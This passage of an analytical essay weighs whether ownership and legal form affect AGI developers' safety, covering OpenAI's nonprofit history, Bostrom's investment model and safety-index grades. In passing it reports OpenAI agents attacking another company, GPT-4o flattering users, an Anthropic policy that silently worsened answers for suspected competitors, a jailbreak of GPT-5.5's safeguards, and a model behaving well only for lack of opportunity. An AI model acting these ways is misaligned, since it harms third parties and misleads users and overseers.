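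OpenAI's decision about its IPO involved much more money. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. In September, Altman said it would not happen that year because, with so much happening on safety, it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". He told Fortune that OpenAI first had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

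The argument is reasonable, because a listed company has to satisfy public shareholders every quarter, and Altman may have wanted to avoid that while making expensive decisions about safety. But he also said "we don't feel pressure on that", which suggests that OpenAI could easily wait. It could still raise money privately, and it left open the possibility of listing in 2027. The delay did not restrict what OpenAI could train or sell, and it launched a version of ChatGPT for banks the same week.

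Sceptics can point to more self-interested reasons for waiting. An IPO would have required OpenAI to describe its legal risks to investors, who can sue if a company misleads them. OpenAI Report Card lists several of those risks. California's attorney general was investigating the security incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. A House committee was examining Altman's business interests, and ten state attorneys general asked the securities regulator to look into them before any IPO. Critics also thought OpenAI was seeking good publicity when it appointed a well-known safety researcher to its nonprofit board two days before Altman's interview. Fear of a poor reception would explain the postponement about as well as concern for safety does. Anthropic faced much of the same public alarm that autumn and sold its shares in November.

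### Do developers with unusual legal forms score better?

It is easy to pick episodes like these to suit an argument, but the AI Safety Index applies the same questions to nine developers. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded the developers in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. The institute then averaged the grades. On the index's scale, 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

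| Developer | Legal form | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects directors | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | 0.88 | D- | F |
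| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a for-profit company | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | For-profit company | 0.33 | F | F |

The two public benefit corporations rank first and second, averaging 2.47 against 0.93 for the other seven. If the order were random, they would take the top two places one time in 36.

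Part of this is circular, because the experts took legal structure into account. It is one of four indicators in the governance area, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. But removing that area changes little. Without it, a rough calculation from the published grades gives Anthropic about 2.6, OpenAI 2.3 and Google DeepMind 2.1.

The bigger difficulty is that the companies chose their own legal forms. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they chose a structure, and they might have run an ordinary corporation much the same way. The two PBCs are also rich American companies with large research staffs. So is Google DeepMind, which has no special legal form but still scores closer to OpenAI than to Meta. Separating the effect of legal form from the effects of founders, wealth and country would require many more developers, including careless ones with a public-benefit structure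 and careful ones without. With only two PBCs and seven other developers, almost any trait that Anthropic and OpenAI share would explain the ranking as well as their legal form does.

Openness is one such trait. The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose and cannot verify their claims. The five developers that answered its questionnaire took the top five places. They may be safer, or just more willing to describe what they do. The index also gives credit for some things other than safety practices, such as endorsing a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

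Following one company through a change of corporate form would avoid some of these problems, but the index has few useful cases. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after its founding, and gave up that status in May 2024, before the index's first edition came out. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Its grade has since fallen from C+ to C, but its score is within a few hundredths of a C+, and the nonprofit had formal control both before and after the restructuring.

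### What happened when nursing homes changed owners

Researchers have run a much better test in American nursing homes, thousands of which provide similar care under different owners. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues, 2024) studied homes bought by private equity firms, which typically borrow heavily to buy companies and aim to sell them at a profit within several years.

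The researchers could not just compare death rates, because nursing homes owned by private equity took in healthier patients on average, which would have hidden any harm. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and whether the nearest one is owned by private equity should have little to do with how ill they are, so the researchers used distance to separate the effect of ownership from that of patients' health. They estimated from the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, that going to a private equity home raised short-term mortality by about 11%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, about 11 more would die. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined, which helps explain the result.

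The estimate applies to patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance, and it assumes that distance affects their survival only through that choice. It is still far stronger evidence than any of the AI cases, and it shows that owners' incentives can cause deaths in a regulated industry whose staff presumably care about their patients. This can happen because owners see nurses' wages in the accounts every month, while families and Medicare find it hard to judge the quality of care.

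The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. Most American nursing homes were already run for profit, so the study mainly compares one kind of profit-seeking owner with another and offers little evidence about how a charity would run them. Private equity firms also tend to cut costs in a mature business, whereas AI investors have been paying for growth, and founders hold the votes in several of the main developers. Finally, deaths in nursing homes are common enough for researchers to estimate a rate, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes.

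Private equity ownership can also improve a business. Bernstein and Sheen (2016), in *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, found that chain restaurants in Florida committed fewer health violations after private equity firms bought them. Inspectors visit restaurants, and diners who see a dirty table can eat elsewhere. Users could likewise see that a version of GPT-4o was flattering them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. But customers have no similar way to notice that a developer has cut its research on controlling future systems.

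## What is the case for keeping AGI research commercial?

Defenders of commercial research argue that a developer learns most about a system when large numbers of people use it for their own purposes, so selling each generation helps to make the next one safe. For example, OpenAI found out how much GPT-4o flattered people only after ChatGPT's users had tried it.

### Learning from each release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes it can learn something from each about the next. It calls the policy of releasing them in turn iterative deployment. OpenAI once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a laboratory could only practise for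 the moment by treating each system with far more caution than its apparent abilities warranted. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator, which it at first withheld for fear of malicious use.

The argument is most persuasive for rare faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every million conversations. A team that reads 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing this, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce about 100 examples daily. Real-world use also reveals faults that depend on the setting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a sepsis prediction tool whose faults appeared only when hospitals used it.

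Gradual release may also help the rest of society. Schools that have dealt with chatbots writing passable essays can change their exams before chatbots write excellent ones.

All this works only if somebody notices the fault. Complaints did less to stop GPT-4o's milder flattery, and a criminal who gets useful help from a model will not report it. If a future model behaved well only because it lacked the chance to do serious harm, years of ordinary use would reveal nothing wrong. OpenAI partly concedes this, warning that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

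The developer must also be able to undo the mistake. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o's update because it controlled the computers running the model, but it could not have undone an attack that somebody had already carried out with the model's help. Gradual release therefore works better for faults that cause small, repeated harms than for faults that cause enormous harm once.

Finally, each model has to be only a modest step beyond the last. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools the models develop. In 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in roughly this way, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Because the public can try only the less dangerous models, developers learn less from public use as the risks grow.

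Developers can learn from releasing a model without charging users. A charity could release its models, and a government laboratory could lend its own to hospitals and schools. But a free service for hundreds of millions of people is expensive to run, and a business that relies on a model for paid work will probably complain sooner than a casual user when the model fails. However, a company that needs revenue may release its next model before it has learned what it could from the last one.

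### Safety that customers will pay for

Businesses want to avoid models that invent legal precedents, leak their documents or delete their files, so a developer that prevents these failures can win customers. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on this. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (2026) describes Claude as the model many companies prefer to OpenAI's, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers. Claude's skill at writing software may also explain much of this preference.

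His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has made the argument more generally, telling WIRED that "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" in an interview reproduced in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash-test studies, which may alarm people at first but can help sell the car once they learn what the company changed in response. She also thought Anthropic's products were setting something like minimum safety standards for the market, because customers would expect the same from its rivals.

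The comparison with cars also shows the limits of customer demand for safety. A crash test mainly shows buyers how well a car protects the people inside it, and they have less reason to pay for a design that is gentler on pedestrians. Similarly, a bank will pay for a model that keeps its records private, but it gains almost nothing if that model refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen. It gains even less from research on controlling systems that do not exist yet, or from delaying a model for six months. Some precautions annoy customers, as when a safeguard against hacking blocks a legitimate security test.

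Independent organisations also crash cars and publish the results. Buyers of AI have much less information. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past the safeguards on the model's hacking abilities, in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers it used had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so customers had to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

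Dario Amodei doesn't seem to believe that safety fully pays for itself. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made this harder to bear (reported by Fortune (2026)). If customers rewarded all of that work, it would relieve the pressure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is also consistent with customers rewarding safety only in part. It found that more organisations were adopting policies for responsible AI, but that this work was not keeping pace with the spread of the technology.

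### Wider access and divided power

A company that wants revenue has a reason to get as many people as possible to use its models. OpenAI (2026) lists "democratization" first among the principles in its public policy agenda, and says that it offers ChatGPT free so that everyone can share in the opportunities AI creates. It reports that as many women as men use its tools, and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. The income figure is weak evidence of broad access, because the great majority of the world's workers earn less than that. Still, a free service funded by advertising and subscriptions probably reaches far more people than a research laboratory without products would.

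Defenders of commercial AGI research also argue that power over the technology is safer spread among several competing firms than held by one central project. If one firm abuses its position, its customers and researchers can leave for a rival. A single project, whether run by a government or a company, would not face that threat.

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, supports part of this argument in his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but thinks that confining the research to a few trusted groups would be the wrong response. He argues that "safety is error correction". Medicine and aviation became safer because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and a closed laboratory excludes most of those people.

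However, Konwinski thinks commerce has already produced the concentration he fears. Universities that made many of the early breakthroughs can hardly study the systems built on them. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. A defender of the market could call the reversal a success for competition and criticism, but Konwinski objects that Anthropic had assumed "the decision was theirs to make".

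Konwinski would build a research commons, open to scientists from many institutions and funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He points to the internet, which began as a research network with open protocols and later supported whole industries. This history is a problem for anyone who cites him to defend the present laboratories, because the internet companies came after the shared foundations. It is also a slight problem for Konwinski, who admits that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets and hopes that tighter funding would push its researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

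Konwinski does not weigh the risk that competition creates a race. More firms mean less power for each, so anyone who fears a tyrant more than an accident will want many developers. But more firms also mean more rivals trying to arrive first, and in Gan's model of three laboratories that race was a large part of the danger. Anyone who fears an accident more may therefore want only one developer.

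### Bostrom's open global investment model

The most developed proposal for keeping AGI commercial is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which would leave the research in one or more companies and let people all over the world own them.

The plan starts with a publicly traded company. Individuals, pension funds and charities could buy shares, and so could foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom would like independent organisations with a duty to benefit humanity to hold a significant portion.

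The company could then issue several classes of share to separate voting rights from rights to profit. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The company might restrict the other two classes to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and might give some Class C shares to its founders. Suppose it issued a billion shares in the proportions below.

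| Class | Votes per share | Number of shares | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 900 million | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 10 | 90 million | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1,000 | 10 million | 1% | 84.7% |

These share numbers are invented, and Bostrom says both profits and votes would ideally be spread widely. But the example shows how easily a company could share its profits with the world while a small group kept control.

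Foreign investors would also need to believe that the host government, most likely the United States, would not seize the company once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests public pledges against nationalisation and punitive taxes, written into law and treaties if possible. The company could place data centres in several countries so that no single government could take them all. It could also give a group of countries cryptographic keys and build its data centres to run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. If the United States broke its promises, those countries could shut the data centres down by withholding approval.

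Finally, governments would decide what the company may do. The host government could forbid it to release an unsafe product or stop it from developing more advanced models until it met certain standards. Because AI may change faster than anyone can write regulations, Bostrom expects that officials might need to meet the company's managers regularly or work inside the company. A risky project would then need the consent of both the company and the government.

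He takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. With several, a firm that refuses to build a harmful product may simply leave the sale to a competitor. A single firm could pause without that risk, and the host government might help create it by restricting its rivals' access to chips and waiving antitrust laws.

### Bostrom's reasons, and the objections

Bostrom compares the model mainly with national and international AGI projects, and tentatively prefers it, partly for its inclusiveness. An American government project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He measures the difference with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans held equal stakes in a national project and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient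 for worldwide ownership of company shares is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal, and taxes on the company's profits would spread the gains further.

That comparison holds for profits but may not hold for control. If a few founders held all the Class C shares in the table, and everyone else's shares were distributed as the world's shares are now, the coefficient for votes would be about 0.99, worse than for the national project. Bostrom's figure for the national project is also generous, since he assumes every American has equal influence over the project.

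Another reason is that a foreign government or business leader with a stake in the company would lose money by sabotaging it, and might feel less need to race against it. Powerful shareholders at home would also have reason to oppose a seizure of the company. Bostrom claims only that rivals' efforts might become less urgent or smaller. He grants that China would probably keep its own projects, because the United States might refuse to export the best systems whoever owned the shares.

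Wide ownership could also reduce the externality that makes companies underspend on precautions, although Bostrom makes only the related point that AGI would affect shareholders in ways beyond their profits. If everyone on Earth held an equal stake and an equal vote, the same people would gain from haste and bear the risk, so they would want the company to pay for any test worth its cost to society. Actual shareholding is far from equal, and Bostrom notes that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares.

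His last main reason is that the model is practical. It needs no new institution or large sum of public money, and it relies on property law that courts have enforced for centuries. The present companies would probably accept it. He described the situation in June 2025 as already roughly matching the model. Since then the public has been able to buy shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, which owns xAI. This has widened access to profits much more than to control, because ordinary shareholders have little say at either company.

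Critics object that the plan would reward and entrench the companies' current owners. Some think founders and early investors made the world more dangerous by starting the race, and should not receive a fortune and lasting influence for it. Bostrom has replied that they acted under the existing rules, and that governments could tax the largest gains more, for example by adding 10% on gains above a trillion dollars. The plan would stop working only if taxes approached confiscation.

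A more worrying objection is that the arrangement could become permanent. Bostrom means it to last only until superintelligence arrives, when people may need to rethink government altogether. By then, critics argue, the company might be the most powerful organisation in history and able to block any change it disliked. The laws, scattered data centres and influential shareholders that protect it from unjust expropriation would make this worse, because they would also make it harder to seize the company when doing so was justified.

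The same shareholders could make AGI development harder to stop. Bostrom's paper compares ways of building AGI and does not address whether anyone should build it. If researchers concluded that they could not yet control such a system and governments wanted a long pause, pension funds and foreign treasuries around the world could lose a lot of money. The host government could still legally halt the work, but it would have given millions of people a reason to oppose a halt.

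### Institutions outside the laboratories

Both sides of this debate assume that who owns the developers matters a great deal. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this, although it does not discuss ownership. It sets out the outlook of a nonprofit research group that the three announced in November 2026. They expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those abilities.

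Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They go further than sceptics usually do and ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They also expect capable models to remain widely available, so they would rely on many defences besides training models to behave well, and they call society's resilience the most neglected of these.

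Changing who owns an AI laboratory may do little for a hospital that cannot test an AI tool or a power company with weak computer security. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* finds detailed plans for building more capable systems and aligning them with human values, but little discussion of preparing society to absorb them. OpenAI partly agrees. Its *AI progress and recommendations* proposes an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity, where software, standards and emergency teams together, rather than any single company or policy, kept the internet's risks tolerable. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a view that gives much of the safety work to others, though that doesn't make the view wrong.

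But outside institutions cannot control every risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company, which did not depend on any hospital or regulator adopting AI. Kapoor himself has supported controls on developers. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), which he wrote with people who expect much faster change, calls for transparency from developers, independent audits, and measures to prevent AI systems from improving themselves unmonitored. Those controls apply inside the laboratory, where an owner who wants speed or secrecy could obstruct them.

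How much time governments have also matters. Dario Amodei has recommended starting with transparency laws and using what they reveal to write stricter laws later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, which would leave governments almost no time for the later laws. Kapoor and colleagues think AI still lags on long, open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers frontier AI agents produced in their first tests. A slower advance would give hospitals, regulators and courts time to prepare. If Amodei's forecast is closer to the truth, the people who own and run the laboratories will make many of the most important decisions before those institutions are ready.

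## Why did OpenAI's first nonprofit structure give way?

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that began as a charity, so its first decade is the best test so far of whether a nonprofit can keep control of AGI research once the work becomes expensive and the results valuable. In May 2025 the nonprofit still had formal control, but it had agreed to drop the limit on investors' profits. Its board had also failed to enforce its most important decision, the firing of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.

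### What donors promised and what they gave

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its funders had committed $1 billion, a figure chosen partly to impress. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), which published some of the founders' emails after Musk sued it, Musk urged them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. He gave less than $45 million. TechStory reports, citing tax filings, that the nonprofit received $133.2 million from all donors up to 2021, about 13% of the announced sum.

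Meanwhile the research was getting more expensive. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now combine hundreds of chips in one large experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later Sutskever asked to expand from 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. He put the cost at no more than about $18 million over the next year, which donors could have paid. But he expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially, and thought that AGI might require almost $10 billion of hardware. These figures come from a larger set of emails that OpenAI (2024) released that December.

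In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to Altman's later testimony, reported in TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. At that rate, raising $10 billion would have taken 200 years. Brockman had found that wealthy people who took AGI seriously had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk thought OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Even United Way, which calls itself the world's largest privately funded nonprofit, was raising only $4.6 billion a year (Fortune, 2019).

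So donations probably could not have paid for the laboratory the founders wanted, one that produced the world's best AI results every year, though they might well have covered one that studied safety or worked a few years behind the leaders. Part of the shortage also came from a dispute among the founders. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017 while they were negotiating over a for-profit OpenAI, in which he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The others refused, and he left in February 2018 after proposing that Tesla absorb the laboratory.

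OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against Musk, but one of them reflects badly on OpenAI. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions in the negotiations. They wrote that they had not pressed Musk about who would control AGI because they thought their equity was good enough. OpenAI had no investors or products at that point, yet the prospect of owning shares had already affected two founders' judgement.

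### A company with a ceiling on its profits

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff, about 100 people, into a new company, OpenAI LP. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose main legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from the year before. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company. According to OpenAI, only directors without a financial interest could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example over payouts.

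OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their original stake. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would keep all returns up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million.

The cap would therefore benefit the public only if OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history. OpenAI expected this, predicting that it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. But *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) reports that the Observer called the cap "so high that it might as well not exist".

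The Observer was too pessimistic. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less, its $300 billion valuation in early 2025 would have brought them to the cap of 100 times their investment, ignoring dilution from later rounds. Later investors negotiated their own limits, which Altman described in 2021 as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. OpenAI had also begun to loosen the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-times limit by 20% a year from 2025. At that pace, it would pass 600 times within about ten years.

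OpenAI's plans for earning money changed even faster. In March 2019 it said it would focus on developing technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI to work out how to produce a return. Four months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and became the preferred partner for selling whatever OpenAI built short of AGI. Brockman saw no contradiction, telling Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology and would refuse if a licence went against the mission.

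That freedom existed on paper, but became harder to use as OpenAI came to depend on its investors. By the 2026 trial, they had put in about $175 billion, by Altman's estimate (TechYes), more than 1,300 times what the donors gave.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

The original design strictly separated research from commerce on one point. Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would declare when OpenAI had reached it. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Once the board had declared AGI, the nonprofit could use it in whatever way most benefited humanity. *Not for Private Gain* suggests this could have included subsidising access, or even handing control to a government body.

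Press reports in December 2024 said that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the total its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive.

A profit figure is easier to check than a claim about human abilities, but using one undermined the purpose of the clause. The nonprofit would take charge of AGI only once OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay those investors in full. A system that could do most human jobs would not qualify if it cost too much to run at a profit.

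Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025. Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI and access to its technology, including AGI models, through 2032, according to Fortune (2025). An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or until 2030, as TelecomTalk reports. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Microsoft would also reportedly keep receiving roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI.

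The panel removed an obvious conflict of interest, because OpenAI's board could no longer settle the question alone. But the answer now mattered much less to the public, because it no longer kept AGI out of an investor's hands and instead affected how the two companies would divide revenue and research secrets.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody seriously doubted their power to do so. The directors owed their duty to the mission, the investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Altman was back by November 22, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

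The pressure to reinstate Sam Altman came from people whom the 2019 paperwork could not bind. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, according to Feldman and colleagues. Microsoft offered to hire them, so the threat was credible. Many also stood to lose a lot of money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company.

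In their letter, OpenAI's employees complained that the board had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". For a charity whose purpose is safe AGI, that could be true. But the directors could not really have stopped the work, because OpenAI's most valuable assets were researchers who could resign within a week and models that Microsoft already had a licence to use. If the board had held out, it might have kept control of a company with no staff while the same people continued the same research at an ordinary corporation.

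Some people blame the directors' own conduct for the outcome. The directors gave the public one vague accusation, warned Microsoft only minutes beforehand, and never showed the staff a clear example of what Altman had done wrong. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, had both raised concerns about Altman, but within three days both had signed the letter demanding his return. No legal structure would solve a board's failure to keep the support of its own allies.

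WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to review the episode, supported part of this account in March 2024. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's behaviour did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to remove him to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified in 2026 that they had doubted Altman's truthfulness, as UNB reports.

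A better explanation might have kept more of the staff on the board's side, because employees can judge an accusation of lying for themselves. It would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the money employees expected from selling their shares. The episode showed how little practical power the board had, even if WilmerHale was right and the dispute was not a direct contest between safety and profit. A board that could not replace the chief executive would also struggle to stop a major launch that he, the staff and the investors all wanted, although delaying one product would provoke less resistance than dismissing him did.

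### The attempt to end nonprofit control

In October 2024, investors put money into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, on condition that it become a for-profit business within two years. Otherwise their investment would turn into debt, according to a New York Times report that Feldman and colleagues cite. OpenAI acknowledged in a court filing, quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, that investors had insisted on being able to reclaim their money with interest if the company failed to "simplify its capital structure".

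In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run and control the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

*Not for Private Gain* answered that the board could already consider investors' interests when doing so served the mission, and that OpenAI apparently wanted to consider them even when it didn't serve the mission. The letter also argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The plan put no price on control, because the nonprofit would only exchange its existing claim on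 profits for shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California would lose their power to enforce a duty to the public over the development of AGI, and only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit.

The nonprofit's board dropped the plan on May 5, 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation and become one of its large shareholders, but that the profit caps would end.

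| | Company of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The public benefit corporation's own board | The nonprofit, which chooses the corporation's directors |
| What investors can earn | Up to a cap, 100 times the stake in the first round | No cap, according to press reports | No cap |
| What the nonprofit receives | All profits above the caps | Shares | Shares |

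The reversal suggests that investors cared more about the caps than about who appointed the board. The Information reported that OpenAI contended uncapped ordinary shares would satisfy its commitments to the investors Thrive Capital and SoftBank. The change also made a public listing possible again. Altman said that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but that the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). The opponents were therefore right that OpenAI could raise capital without ending nonprofit control. Investors may also have found that control easier to accept after seeing how the board fared in November 2023.

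Altman defended removing the caps by saying they had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition tends to hold profits down, but if investors had expected it to keep their returns below the caps, the caps would have cost them nothing. They may have disliked the complexity of the old arrangement, but they probably also saw a fair chance of earning more than it allowed.

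### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, and on August 5 that year he filed the case that later went to trial. He claimed that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. He said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but let a jury hear the claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk also claimed that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them break the trust. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he wanted about $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts.

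OpenAI (2025) argued before the trial that no charitable trust existed and that Musk had no right to enforce one. It also denied ever promising to stay a nonprofit forever, and said that Musk had sued because he could not control the company (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The founders' own records partly support each side. Notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI published, record Musk looking for a way to turn the nonprofit into "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". He was clearly willing to give up the nonprofit form, but seems to have expected the new company to keep a charitable character.

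On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form and did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", The American Bazaar reports. Musk called the decision a licence to loot charities and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He could also pursue separate antitrust claims in a second phase of the case, according to Swift (2026).

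Musk's main claim had a three-year time limit, so it failed if the harm he alleged occurred before August 5, 2021. Such limits protect organisations from old grievances, but they work poorly when an organisation's purpose changes slowly. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. If a donor's three years to sue began then, they ended in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake.

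The verdict did not settle whether donations to OpenAI created a trust, whether its early statements about being a nonprofit were binding, or whether any of the later changes betrayed its charitable purpose. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. Musk was especially ill-suited to that role because he owned a competitor and had once sought control of OpenAI. But few other donors could afford such a case, and the public has no general right to bring one. Enforcement therefore fell mainly to the two attorneys general, who preferred to negotiate. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, and that October both reached agreements with OpenAI that let the restructuring go ahead on conditions.

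## What can OpenAI's nonprofit still decide, and has it used that power?

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the new company, far less than Microsoft, employees and other investors together, who could normally outvote it. The Foundation's control therefore depends on a special class of share and on the restructuring agreements. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, recorded OpenAI's commitments in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured much the same terms, which the Delaware Department of Justice listed in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

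### The powers on paper

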